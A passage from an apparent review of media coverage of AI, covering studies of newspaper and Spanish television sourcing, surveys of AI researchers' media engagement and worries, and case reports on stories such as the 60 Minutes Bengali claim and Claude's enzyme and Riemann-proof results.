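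João Magalhães of the University of Manchester and Rik Smit of the University of Groningen also doubt that the press has systematically hyped AI. Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises their study of The New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023, a period that includes ChatGPT's first ten months. They found fascination with such systems but also a good deal of tension, including comparisons with nuclear weapons. All three newspapers presented AI as something that will inevitably transform society in ways nobody can foresee. But Magalhães thinks that treating AI as inevitable served the large technology companies, and that reporters should have given more space to people who call for resistance.

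In *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, Barakat (2024) counted the people quoted and mentioned in a sample of New York Times articles from January to March 2024. Of the people quoted, 67% worked in commercial technology. Civil society organisations supplied 3.5% of the people mentioned. Reporters tended to treat company employees as the experts on what a system could do and to cast academics and campaigners as sceptics. One article called a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, an "outside expert". Barakat does not give the number of articles in the sample, so the precision of the 67% is hard to judge. That figure also covers everyone quoted from the industry, most of whom may have been executives rather than researchers.

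Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what each team counted. A reporter writing about a new chatbot might quote two executives and one professor, then spend most of the article on the chatbot's mistakes. Brennen and Nielsen would record a product story with two industry sources out of three. Zai and colleagues would record that the reporter did most of the interpreting, and Vicsek and colleagues would record that drawbacks outweighed benefits. All three results would be accurate, but only the first would seem to be evidence of promotional coverage.

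The sampling period matters too. According to Vicsek and colleagues, the number of AI articles in their three newspapers peaked in 2019 and then fell. Their sample comes from the period of lower coverage, when reporters may have been unusually disillusioned. In *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019) noted that the negative share of coverage in five newspapers grew along with the total between 2009 and 2018. The number of articles rose sharply again after ChatGPT launched in November 2022, but the sample of Vicsek and colleagues had already ended. Since none of these counts goes beyond 2024, they are weak evidence about what people read and watch now.

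If hype means a claim stronger than its evidence, none of these teams measured it. They would have had to compare each article with the research behind it, as Sumner and colleagues did for press releases. Counting superlatives is much easier, but it doesn't measure accuracy, because an article can correctly call a system revolutionary or misreport a result in sober language. Vicsek and colleagues quote a Wall Street Journal article from June 2022 that reported researchers as saying it was time to reset expectations of AI. Readers who took this as a forecast would have been misled, since ChatGPT appeared five months later.

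### Television and other media

Few studies count who speaks about AI on the air. None of the studies above examines radio, podcasts or current science magazines separately, and the analysis of Scientific American and New Scientist stops in the early 1970s. *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes online video. It analyzes 21,773 items about language models in health from news sites, research press releases, YouTube, TikTok and Reddit, published in the two years after ChatGPT's launch. The tone was generally positive and became more so. The risks mentioned were mostly about wrong information, and few items explained that the models generate new text instead of looking up answers. TikTok and Reddit users paid less attention to risks than professional writers did. The study did not examine which experts described the models.

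*AI as news content on Spanish television channels* (Díaz Monsalvo and López Vidales, 2024) analysed 256 items about AI from the news programmes of La 1, Antena 3 and Telecinco between January 2023 and February 2024. On average, an item lasted 90 seconds and contained about three statements, so most speakers probably had time for only a sentence or two. Only eight items were interviews, and Antena 3 made five of them for its website.

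The table shows how many times some of the groups appeared, and how many of these appearances were in items that were wholly positive or wholly negative about AI. The rest were in mixed or neutral items.

| Source | Appearances | In positive items | In negative items |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems | 92 | 26% | 28% |
| Engineers | 91 | 41% | 21% |
| Company heads | 65 | 38% | 20% |
| Teachers and professors | 54 | 17% | 31% |
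| Police, courts and security experts | 44 | 11% | 64% |
| Researchers | 32 | 50% | 13% |

Researchers made up about 6% of the 578 sources. This figure undercounts AI researchers, because engineers and professors had their own categories and a machine learning researcher could have been placed in any of the three. The most common source was AI itself, meaning that the programme used a chatbot's text, an artificial voice or a generated picture as part of the story. Company heads made up 11% of the sources on air and about 18% on the channels' websites, so in this case industry was less prominent on television than in writing.

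Half of the researchers' 32 appearances were in wholly positive items and only four were in wholly negative ones. The numbers are small, but the websites showed the same tendency more strongly. The most likely reason is that journalists need different sources for different stories. They ask researchers and doctors about a medical advance, but they need the police and a lawyer for a story about faked nude pictures of schoolgirls, a case that Spanish television covered in September 2023. Viewers of these programmes therefore saw researchers mainly in connection with good news about AI, even though the items as a whole were fairly evenly split: 34% were positive, 27% negative, 35% both and the rest neutral.

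Researchers also had to compete with digital images representing AI, which filled almost 18% of the running time in shots of about three seconds. These images took up 16 seconds of an average item, longer than the ten-second statements that the two private channels often used to open their stories.

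## Surveys and interviews of AI researchers about dealing with the media

Counts of news items leave out researchers who declined interviews and those whom journalists never contacted, so finding out why most researchers do not appear requires asking them.

### Appearances by AI researchers in Flanders

Vandenbroucke, Smets and Peeters (2024), in *Science communication and AI in Flanders*, report a survey of AI researchers in the Dutch-speaking north of Belgium. In spring 2024 they took names from the websites of Flemish universities and AI labs and emailed 426 researchers, research institutions and university communication offices. A research funding agency and some of the researchers also passed the questionnaire on. It was filled in by 130 people from nine institutions, more than nine in ten of them doctoral students, postdocs or professors.

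Only 26 of the 130 respondents (20%) had appeared in the Flemish media to talk about AI. Of these, about 70% (18 people) had been in newspapers, 61.5% (16) on radio, 58% (15) in magazines and weeklies, and 46% (12) on television. On average, they had appeared in more than two of these four media, so researchers who get into one medium seem to get into others as well. Television was the least common, with about 9% of all respondents having appeared on it.

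Half of the 26 researchers were professors, 73% were men and 58% were under 40. Gender, age, position and attitude did not predict who had appeared in the media, but with only 26 cases the survey could have missed all but large differences. Those who considered themselves experts in AI were more likely to have appeared. Broadcasters may therefore hear from more confident researchers, although being introduced as an expert could also make a researcher more confident.

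The respondents chose themselves, and because the questionnaire circulated freely, nobody can calculate a proper response rate. If people who care about science communication were more likely to answer, the true share with media experience is below 20%. If busy professors who are often on the radio ignored the email, it is higher. Vandenbroucke and colleagues accept that the sample is not representative but think it still supports meaningful conclusions. This is reasonable for the kinds of obstacle researchers face, but the percentages are rougher estimates.

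### Obstacles and motives

Half of the respondents said they had not been invited to appear in the media, which was the most common obstacle. No interest in appearing was the answer from 28%, and some cited a lack of time. Only 7% worried about damage to their scientific reputation.

These answers weaken the advice from the AI100 panel and the speakers at the 2023 conference that AI researchers should simply make themselves more available, because a willing researcher will not be interviewed if no reporter knows them. Encouragement might do more for the 28%, if their lack of interest comes from never having tried.

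Respondents who saw benefits in media work said it could make them better known among colleagues and bring them industry contacts, offers of collaboration and funding. Researchers who want funding or industry contacts have some reason to make their work sound promising.

About 31% of respondents always or regularly had difficulty explaining complex AI topics, 48% occasionally did, and 21.5% never did. Some thought their research was too technical for a general audience. One respondent wrote that media work brings visibility but "requires a lot of pedagogy with journalists", who often want to put a twist on a story that needs more nuance.

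A survey from another technical field found even less enthusiasm for dealing with the media. Voicu (2025), in *Predictors of media engagement*, invited 1,835 materials scientists in Germany between October 2020 and February 2021 and received 225 usable answers. Only 9% said they were very likely to approach the media in the next six months. The figure was 32% among the 57 who had dealt with journalists in the previous five years and 1% among the rest.

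Voicu then used a regression to separate the possible reasons. The odds of being willing roughly doubled with each step up a five-point scale of how much people thought their peers and supervisors expected them to engage. Seeing colleagues in the media made no clear difference. About half (51%) thought a lighter workload would be important support, while 70% wanted science communication to be a regular part of their organisation. Voicu suggests that workload may have rated low because these scientists did so little media work that they hadn't yet found it a burden. Materials science also gets less news coverage than AI does, so the figures are a poor guide to how many AI researchers would be willing.

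Climate scientists, whom the AI100 panel held up as a model, are far more involved with the media. Voicu cites a 2013 German study in which two thirds of them reported at least one professional contact with the media per year. That figure differs from the Flemish 20% partly because of definitions, since not every contact leads to an appearance.

Distrust of journalists could be another obstacle, but the Flemish results don't measure it. *Trust undone* (2026) surveyed 4,089 scientists in Germany about whether the COVID-19 years changed how much they trusted journalists and how willing they were to speak to them. The pandemic was unusual because experts were in daily demand and there were angry public arguments about their advice. AI researchers have had a different experience, so they would need a separate survey.

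### Media training and social media

Vandenbroucke and colleagues found two activities that went together with media appearances. The table gives the numbers of people that their percentages imply.

| Respondents | Number | Had appeared in the media | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With media training | 23 | 10 | 43.5% |
| Without media training | 107 | 16 | 15% |
| Active on social media | 69 | 19 | 28% |
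| Not active on social media | 61 | 7 | 12% |

Vandenbroucke and colleagues questioned everybody once and did not establish whether media training came before or after broadcast appearances, as they acknowledge. A press office may send a researcher on a course after a bad first interview, or an ambitious researcher who already sees herself as an expert may seek out both training and appearances. Even in a random sample of this size, the true gap between trained and untrained researchers could be anywhere from about 7 to 50 percentage points.

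Asking for the dates would have helped, though it would not have ruled out ambition as an explanation. A university with more applicants than places on its course could assign the places at random, then count a year later how many applicants with and without a place had given interviews.

Training is not a requirement for media appearances, since 16 of the 26 researchers who had appeared had not taken it. Of those who had taken it, twenty (87%) said it had improved how they prepared for appearances. Only ten of the trained researchers had ever appeared, however, so at least half of those twenty were judging their preparation for something they had not yet done. Their answers also do not show that audiences understood them better or trusted them more.

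Most respondents (72%) expected training to help them at least somewhat in explaining AI to the public. Those who had not taken any said that they lacked time or interest, or that their institution offered no course.

Vandenbroucke and colleagues are less careful about social media, which they call a good way for researchers to make journalists aware of their expertise. The 28% and 12% figures alone cannot support this, because researchers may post about media appearances they have already made, and outgoing people may both post more and appear in the media more. The interviews with science journalists are better support, since the journalists said they increasingly search for experts on LinkedIn, a professional networking site. LinkedIn was also the main platform for 78% of the researchers who used social media, compared with 17% for X.

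### What journalists want from a source

The Flemish journalists wanted information in short, simple pieces and people who give good quotes. Jargon makes extra work for them, because they have to put it into plain language before the deadline. Under time pressure, they go back to scientists who have been quick and clear before, as the British technology journalists in the Reuters Institute's 2019 study also did.

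The scientists wanted journalists to know enough about AI to see why a result matters and ask about it, while the journalists expected the scientists to explain why. Media trainers usually advise researchers to solve this with a hook, a link to something already in the news. For example, someone who studies why image-recognition systems fail on unusual pictures might begin with a self-driving car that misses a pedestrian. Listeners understand this at once, but they may conclude that the research was about cars.

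A journalist can judge in a five-minute call whether a researcher speaks clearly, but judging whether their research is reliable takes much longer. A researcher who answers "it depends what you mean by accuracy" may be passed over for someone who doesn't hesitate, even if the more careful answer is better.

### The worries of the wider field

If reporters choose researchers who sound confident and give good quotes, the researchers on air may hold different opinions from their colleagues. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) argues that a few powerful voices dominate the public debate and that the field is much more varied. The University College London team collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted AI papers to an online archive between January 2020 and February 2024, and emailed a random 99,516 of them. The survey ran from 20 June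 to 22 July 2024.

O'Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6%, but this counts all 7,595 people who started the survey. They analysed answers from 4,260 people, 4.3% of those invited. These respondents worked in 92 countries, and 77% were at universities or research organisations. The questionnaire was in English only, and the researchers assume that people interested in such questions were more likely to answer.

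The team asked respondents, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning each answer up to three. Malicious use was the most common category (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Poor public understanding of AI was at 5.4% and hype at 5.1%. Existential risk, the danger that advanced AI could wipe out humanity or do similarly irreversible harm, was at 3.4%.

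O'Donovan and colleagues contrast this last figure with the prominence of existential risk in media and policy, but they did not measure that prominence. Vicsek and colleagues found few mentions of existential risk in newspaper articles from 2021 and 2022, though coverage may well have changed after ChatGPT's release.

The choice of categories also affects the result. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, who did most of the sorting, concedes that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI. Alignment and control, the problem of getting AI to act in line with human values, was a separate category, with 4.0%. Existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and human disempowerment add up to at most 12%. O'Donovan and colleagues do combine categories when they discuss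 misuse, reporting that nearly 25% of answers mentioned at least one of four related worries.

### One greatest worry, or any worry at all

A bigger problem is that the question allowed only one worry, so the answers cannot show how many researchers hold a particular worry. When the same survey let respondents tick as many harms as they liked from a list, 77% ticked misinformation and fake news, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025). Only 8.8% had named misinformation as their greatest worry. Likewise, the 3.4% who named existential risk may not be the only ones who worry about it.

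In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. They asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5% in most versions of the question and 10% in one. DailyAI, a news site, reported that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

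The two surveys are consistent. A researcher may put the chance of extinction at 5%, think large numbers of fake election videos are nearly certain, and worry more about the videos.

O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they could see the future, and hides how uncertain and divided they are. Some critics also suspect AI Impacts, which ran the survey, of a bias towards the subject. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that AI Impacts received money from backers of effective altruism, a movement whose donors have supported campaigns on existential risk.

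Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied to such objections in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025. The invitation did not mention risk, and respondents who had thought little about the social effects of very advanced AI gave the same median of 5%. This is good evidence that the result did not come from people who were already very worried about AI. Grace also compares the survey's 15% response rate with the UCL survey's 4%. The two rates are not measured the same way, but counting only people who reached the end of each survey still leaves a gap, with about 14% against 5%.

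The 5% figure is much less reliable. Grace accepts that experts' forecasts change with the wording and that it is unclear which disasters they had in mind. In a study Grace cites, people gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower when they saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Grace doubts the effect would generalize. Even so, an answer of "5%" is better evidence that a researcher takes the possibility seriously than of how likely the researcher thinks it is.

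Surveys can ask people whether they agree with a statement instead of having them choose a single option or give a number. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that 78% of the AI experts surveyed agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Somebody could agree with this while thinking catastrophe very unlikely. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. The experts who were least worried were also the least familiar with such ideas.

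All of these surveys are old by the standards of the field. The UCL team finished its fieldwork before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. More recent panels contain different kinds of people. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert surveyed in May and June 2026 gave a 2% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. These experts include industry leaders, policy researchers and economists as well as AI scientists. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) covers 272 specialists in AI risk, who are likely to take the risks more seriously than the average machine-learning researcher. Neither panel can show whether AI researchers' opinions have changed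 since 2024.

### Mixed feelings about AI

Many researchers expect AI to bring both large benefits and serious harm, so asking about their greatest worry gives only part of their view. For *Scientists’ Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*, Bao (2022) emailed 29,655 AI paper authors at American institutions in March and April 2022. About 8% (2,352 people) answered. They rated how likely AI was to have various effects, such as strengthening the economy or threatening personal liberties, and Bao statistically grouped people with similar patterns of answers.

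Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) later compared the scientists with the American public. The table gives their results as O'Donovan and colleagues report them.

| View of AI | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

In the dissertation, Bao counted 21% of the scientists as sceptical and 9% as ambiguous. The sizes of these groups evidently depend a good deal on how the analyst defines them. The ambivalent group was about 41% both times, so that figure deserves more confidence. Bao compared the scientists with a public survey from early 2020, two years before the survey of scientists, and both surveys predate ChatGPT.

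Ambivalent people are hard to represent in a short news item. If a researcher explains both a benefit and a danger, an item as brief as those on Spanish television may include only one of them, and viewers will then take her for an enthusiast or a critic.

On average, the scientists in Bao's survey agreed that it is appropriate for scientists to take an active part in political debates on issues like AI, rating the statement 4.06 out of 5. Those who paid more attention to political news also saw greater risks in AI. The coverage may influence researchers too, or worried researchers may follow the news more closely.

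### Employer and belief in AGI

In the Reuters Institute's 2019 study, scholars with company jobs received most of the news mentions. This would distort what audiences hear if their opinions were very different from those of university researchers, but the differences in the UCL survey were modest. Hype was the greatest worry for 7% of company researchers and 4% of the others, while jobs were the greatest worry for 9% of company researchers and 7% of the others. Karanam reports that the share naming existential risk was about the same in universities and industry. Company researchers were more likely to say that the public worries too much about the risks of AI.

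A researcher's expectations about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that equals or exceeds people at most tasks, made more difference. About half of the respondents (51%) thought AGI was inevitable, and 24% disagreed. Hype was the greatest worry for 2% of those who thought it inevitable and 10% of those who disagreed. Existential risk and alignment were the greatest worry for 5% of the first group and 1% of the second. Producers may therefore get more disagreement by choosing guests with different expectations about AGI than by inviting one from a university and one from a company.

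This comparison covers ordinary authors of papers. Founders and chief scientists, whom reporters often want to interview, may think differently from their staff. A direct test would compare the opinions of researchers who have appeared in the media with those of researchers who have not. O'Donovan and colleagues do not report such a comparison. Vandenbroucke and colleagues know who had appeared, but do not report their respondents' views on the risks of AI.

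### Researchers' views of the public

According to the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the first report on the UCL survey, researchers tend to hold the deficit model, attributing the public's attitudes to a lack of knowledge. They want the public to have a say once systems are in use, but not when researchers and companies decide what to build. Similar shares of respondents in companies and universities agreed that most people do not understand the potential risks of AI and that computer scientists are best placed to understand them.

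The public's main worries about AI give this view little support. O'Donovan and colleagues compared the AI researchers they surveyed with people in a 2023 British survey who had answered the same question about harms. Both groups' top three concerns were disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. The groups differed much more over benefits. In the British survey, 36% did not think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of the researchers.

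Researchers also disagree about what the public needs to learn. One respondent worried that people don't recognise that current AI "is not intelligent but a fancy description of various statistical methods". Anyone who said this on television could expect objections from other AI researchers, half of whom thought in 2024 that AGI was inevitable.

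## Case reports: broadcast and magazine stories from 2023 to 2026

Each case report follows one story from the research to the broadcast or article, and then to its correction or confirmation. This can show where an error came in, which a count of sources cannot. The four stories below are well known, so they do not show how often reporters get AI wrong. They also do not measure the effect on trust, because none of the coverage includes a survey of the people who watched or read it.

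### The Bengali claim on 60 Minutes, 2023

In April 2023 the CBS programme 60 Minutes visited Google for a report on AI. The correspondent, Scott Pelley, told viewers that one of Google's programs had "adapted on its own" after somebody prompted it in Bengali, a language he claimed it was not trained to know. BuzzFeed News reported that James Manyika, a Google vice president, then said the program could "translate all of Bengali" with very little prompting. He added that Google was now trying to get to a thousand languages.

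The false part came from Pelley's narration. Manyika talked about prompting, the questions or examples that a user types in, and did not say that the program had never seen Bengali. Perhaps somebody at Google had told the producers that nobody set out to teach it the language, which may well have been true, but few viewers would have understood the narration to mean that.

Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher at the company Hugging Face, looked into the claim and posted on Twitter on 17 April that it "appears to be a lie" (Mitchell, 2023). She cited a paper in which Google's own researchers reported that Bengali made up 0.026% of the training data for PaLM, a large language model. Fox News gave her figure as 0.006%. Google had trained PaLM on about 780 billion tokens (words or parts of words), so even the smaller share comes to more than 45 million tokens of Bengali, and the larger to roughly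 200 million.

Mitchell assumed the program was Bard, Google's chatbot, because 60 Minutes had not named it. A CBS spokesperson then told The Daily Beast that the clip was about PaLM, which strengthened her case because the paper she had cited was also about PaLM. Her word "lie" is harder to defend, because a misunderstanding between Google and the producers would explain the error just as well.

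Other researchers objected on different grounds. M. Alex O. Vasilescu of MIT wrote that no AI could respond in Bengali unless its training data included Bengali or an overlapping language, such as Assamese or Hindi. AIwire (2023) reported that the linguist Emily Bender asked how anyone could even test whether a program translates "all of Bengali". Her question applies to Manyika's own statement, and examining the training data would not answer it. Google would have needed to say which texts it had tried and how good the translations were.

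Mitchell had co-led Google's AI ethics team until the company fired her in 2021, so a viewer might have suspected a grudge. But anyone could check her criticism against the figure, which Google had already published. In 1958, by contrast, scientists who doubted the reports about the perceptron had to wait four months for Rosenblatt's journal article.

The correction reached several American news sites within days, but it spread less well in Bangladesh, where most people speak Bangla. The Business Standard's *Google AI teaches itself Bangla* kept the false claim in its headline and cited Mitchell lower down. It also attributed a line from Pelley's narration to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. Asia News Network's *Google's AI apparently learned Bangla without any training* (2023), reported from Dhaka on 21 April, put the correction directly under a headline that repeated the error.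 Anyone who read only the headlines would have seen the claim that Mitchell had refuted four days earlier.

CBS News' written version of the segment, *The AI revolution*, does not correct the claim or mention Bengali. It does include Manyika's remark that Bard had read almost everything on the internet, which might have made an attentive reader wonder how any Google model could have missed such a widely spoken language.

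### The superbug hypothesis, 2025

In February 2025 Google introduced an "AI co-scientist", a group of AI agents built on its Gemini model that proposes hypotheses for researchers to test. The best-known example of its use came from José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London. His team had spent years on a question about superbugs, bacteria that resist antibiotics. They had found, but not yet published, that certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria by picking up tails from different viruses.

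Penadés gave the system a short prompt about the problem, and 48 hours later it had reached the same conclusion as his unpublished research. The BBC's *AI cracks superbug problem in two days that took scientists years* described his shock, since the system could not have found that research. He emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his work, and Google replied that it did not, according to Live Science's *Google's AI 'co-scientist' cracked 10-year superbug problem in just 2 days*. He also told the story on Today, BBC Radio 4's morning news programme, according to the technology site BGR.

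The magazine New Scientist reported that the system "was fed everything it needed to find the answer", in a story that the blog Fanatical Futurist (2025) appears to have reposted. The system received the team's 2023 paper on how the same family of DNA elements takes tails from viruses. Penadés agreed that "everything was already published, but in different bits", and said the system had put them together.

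Penadés's two statements are consistent. Nobody had published the conclusion, but other people could have read the findings that led to it. A listener who heard only the radio version could easily have imagined a machine that worked out the biology from nothing. Combining scattered findings is a smaller achievement, though still a considerable one. Penadés's team tried other AI systems on the market and none produced the answer. Some failed even when the team gave them the paper that described it. (The article does not give the number of systems or attempts, so this is only a rough comparison.)

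The contrast between two days and a decade is also misleading. The BBC reported that the team had spent its years "working out and proving" the answer, and the proving took laboratory experiments, which the co-scientist did not do. The co-scientist also offered other explanations, one of which introduced an idea that the scientists began to study. A stricter test would have set the number of guesses in advance, because a correct answer is less impressive as one of five guesses than as the only guess.

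Penadés was well placed to judge whether the system's answer matched his own, but much less able to judge how the system had arrived at it, because he studies bacteria and had only Google's reply about what it had access to. He had no funding from Google, but Google had approached him to test the system, as he explains in Imperial College London's *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*, and he was a co-author with the team that built it. Imperial mentions that users can submit private documents to the system by hand, so an obvious step for a reporter would have been to ask him for the prompt and a list of the documents that went with it.

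The BBC had no plain error to retract. The added context did not spread widely, and other outlets kept telling the simple version. PsyPost, a psychology news site, ran a headline about a biological mystery that took humans a decade to solve. Google DeepMind opened an essay about AI and the validation of scientific ideas with the same story, again stressing that the result was unpublished.

### The enzyme system found by Claude agents, 2026

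The third story began on 23 September 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced that its language model, Claude, had "autonomously discovered" a new enzyme system with "only high-level direction" from its scientists (*Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, 2026). CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool, first attracted attention as an odd pattern of repeated DNA.

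About 950 copies of Claude worked in parallel for 21 hours, searching DNA databases for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They collected about 200,000 of these enzymes, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20. One agent noticed a row of evenly spaced repeats while reading the raw DNA beside the gene for an unusual enzyme in a virus that infects bacteria. It compared the repeats with known families, searched the literature and submitted the find for human review. Anthropic's scientists then showed in the laboratory that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNA molecules when the virus infects a bacterium.

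The scientists did not know what the system was for, and nothing showed that it could edit genes, so some early headlines were more careful than the announcement. The Next Web, a technology site, published *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) on the day of the announcement. A Reuters report the next day, which Deccan Chronicle ran as *Anthropic Says Claude AI Helped Discover Novel Enzyme System* (2026), used "helped discover" instead of "discovered".

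Lucas Harrington, one of the biologists who objected, argued in a widely shared post that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the discovery lies in working out what the system does. MIT Technology Review took up the point on 28 September. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of the article, the magazine called the agents' contribution laboratory grunt work rather than a discovery, but accepted that narrowing 200,000 candidates to a few worth exploring is legitimate science, and that it is notable for a general-purpose chatbot to do it. It complained that asking whether Claude itself made a discovery allows only two answers, breakthrough or failure. MIT Technology Review also made the argument in Japanese, in *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026).

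The other objection came from Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen. The New York Times reported on 27 September that his team had already found the pattern and had been sharing its research with Claude. The Irish Times ran the story the next day as *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Mestre wondered whether Anthropic had learned from his conversations with Claude. Anthropic told The New York Times that it did not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team had no access to them, but Mestre still stopped using Claude.

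Mestre gave CNN a fuller account in October (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (Recul, 2026), an article on an AI news site, summarises what he said. He had kept drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems in a private Claude account, and he called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding". He did not accuse the company of deliberately taking his work and said he could not show that it had. He thought it more plausible that the search had relied on more human direction and existing knowledge than the word "autonomous" suggests.

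### Three claims in one announcement

The "discovery" included several claims, some of which outsiders could check much better than others. They could look at the repeats in the DNA, and a laboratory with the right virus could test whether the repeats produce short RNAs. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer, found the work "genuinely intriguing" and thought it deserved further investigation. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota called the results preliminary.

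It is harder to establish whether the pattern was new. A literature search can show that nobody had published it, but someone may still have seen it. Since Mestre's work was unpublished, outsiders could not compare his evidence with Anthropic's. Even a perfect match would not prove copying, because two groups looking for oddities near the same enzymes may well find the same pattern. Anthropic's records of what went into Claude's training would be better evidence.

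The claim that Claude worked autonomously depends even more on the company. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, the technical report by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, cites transcripts of the agents' sessions as evidence that Claude recognised the repeats by examining the DNA directly. This is relevant evidence, and more than most announcements offer, but all six authors worked at Anthropic. They had also chosen reverse transcriptases as the test case before any agent started. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out that four of the six were senior molecular biologists, and said that such systems do grunt work well when experts guide them. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London was more impressed, because an agent had taken a broad direction and used its own judgement about what mattered in the data.

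To measure the human contribution, an outsider would need the original prompt, the full transcripts and a record of earlier unsuccessful searches. The agents deserve a good deal of credit if the team found this system in a single search, but the scientists deserve more if they ran thirty searches and kept adjusting the prompt.

### How the doubts spread

Not all later coverage included Mestre's objection. On 28 September, China National Radio's website carried a science newspaper's article, *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统* ("AI agents autonomously discover unknown enzyme system"; 张, 2026). The article included Zhang's favourable comment and a clear warning that nobody had shown gene editing, but it did not mention Mestre. It relied on Anthropic's website, and the doubts had appeared in New York only a day earlier, so the reporter may not have known of them. On 29 September, Smithsonian magazine published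 *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026). The summary under the headline called the work a major advancement because the AI had made the discovery "mostly on its own", which was the point in dispute.

Turkish coverage stated the objection more strongly over time. The news agency Anadolu, which had reported the original announcement, gave Mestre's side on 28 September in *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* (2026). Its headline described a biologist who had worked on the system for four years and suspected that he had trained the AI. By 16 October the newspaper Sabah was using the phrase "stolen scientific discovery" in *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (2026), although CNN had reported eight days earlier that Mestre was not alleging deliberate copying. Sabah's headline was an overstatement, as the Smithsonian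 headline had been.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude. The newsletter Understanding AI reported it in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Two months after the argument about the enzymes, an Anthropic employee appeared to be announcing a major success for the company's product.

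The difference was that Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step. A small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms or from something already proved, regardless of who wrote it or why. If any step does not follow, the whole check fails.

No person could have done this by reading. At one line per second, without sleep, 17 million lines would take about 197 days. People still have to check that the theorem at the end is the Riemann hypothesis and that nobody has slipped in an extra assumption. They can do this because the hypothesis takes only a few lines to state, and Lean can list the axioms that a proof depends on.

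The day after the release, following several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). (Mathlib is the shared library of mathematics that Lean's users maintain.) Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, confirmed the result with his own computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He also confirmed a much shorter version of 76,000 lines, which had appeared on 25 November. By then a reporter did not have to rely on Alpöge, Anthropic or Claude to state that the hypothesis was proved.

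Most readers cannot run Lean or would not know what to look for if they did, so they still have to trust somebody. But they can trust people who checked the proof independently and had no need to protect Anthropic's reputation. These people also had a reason to look for errors, since finding one in such a prominent proof would have made them famous. Their checking is much closer to the expert agreement that Irzik and Kurtulmus describe than favourable quotes in a press release are.

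The computer did not check how much of the work Claude had done. Alpöge recalled guiding the approach until, as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", but the Lean files cannot confirm this. A computer also cannot check whether a result is important or who deserves credit for it. When OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced in September 2026 that its agents had solved a million-dollar mathematics problem, a writer in Scientific American asked whether that problem was the one that really mattered. According to *Media Monitor*, the writer did not argue that the solution was wrong. A mathematician also said that OpenAI's models had used some of his work without credit, a complaint much like Mestre's.

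### What made the claims checkable

The table separates what outsiders could examine for themselves from what they had to accept on somebody's word.

| Story | Open to outside checks | Dependent on somebody's word |
|---|---|---|
| Bengali, 2023 | Whether PaLM's training data included Bengali | How well the program translated |
| Superbugs, 2025 | Whether the hypothesis matched the team's results | Whether Google's system had access to unpublished work |
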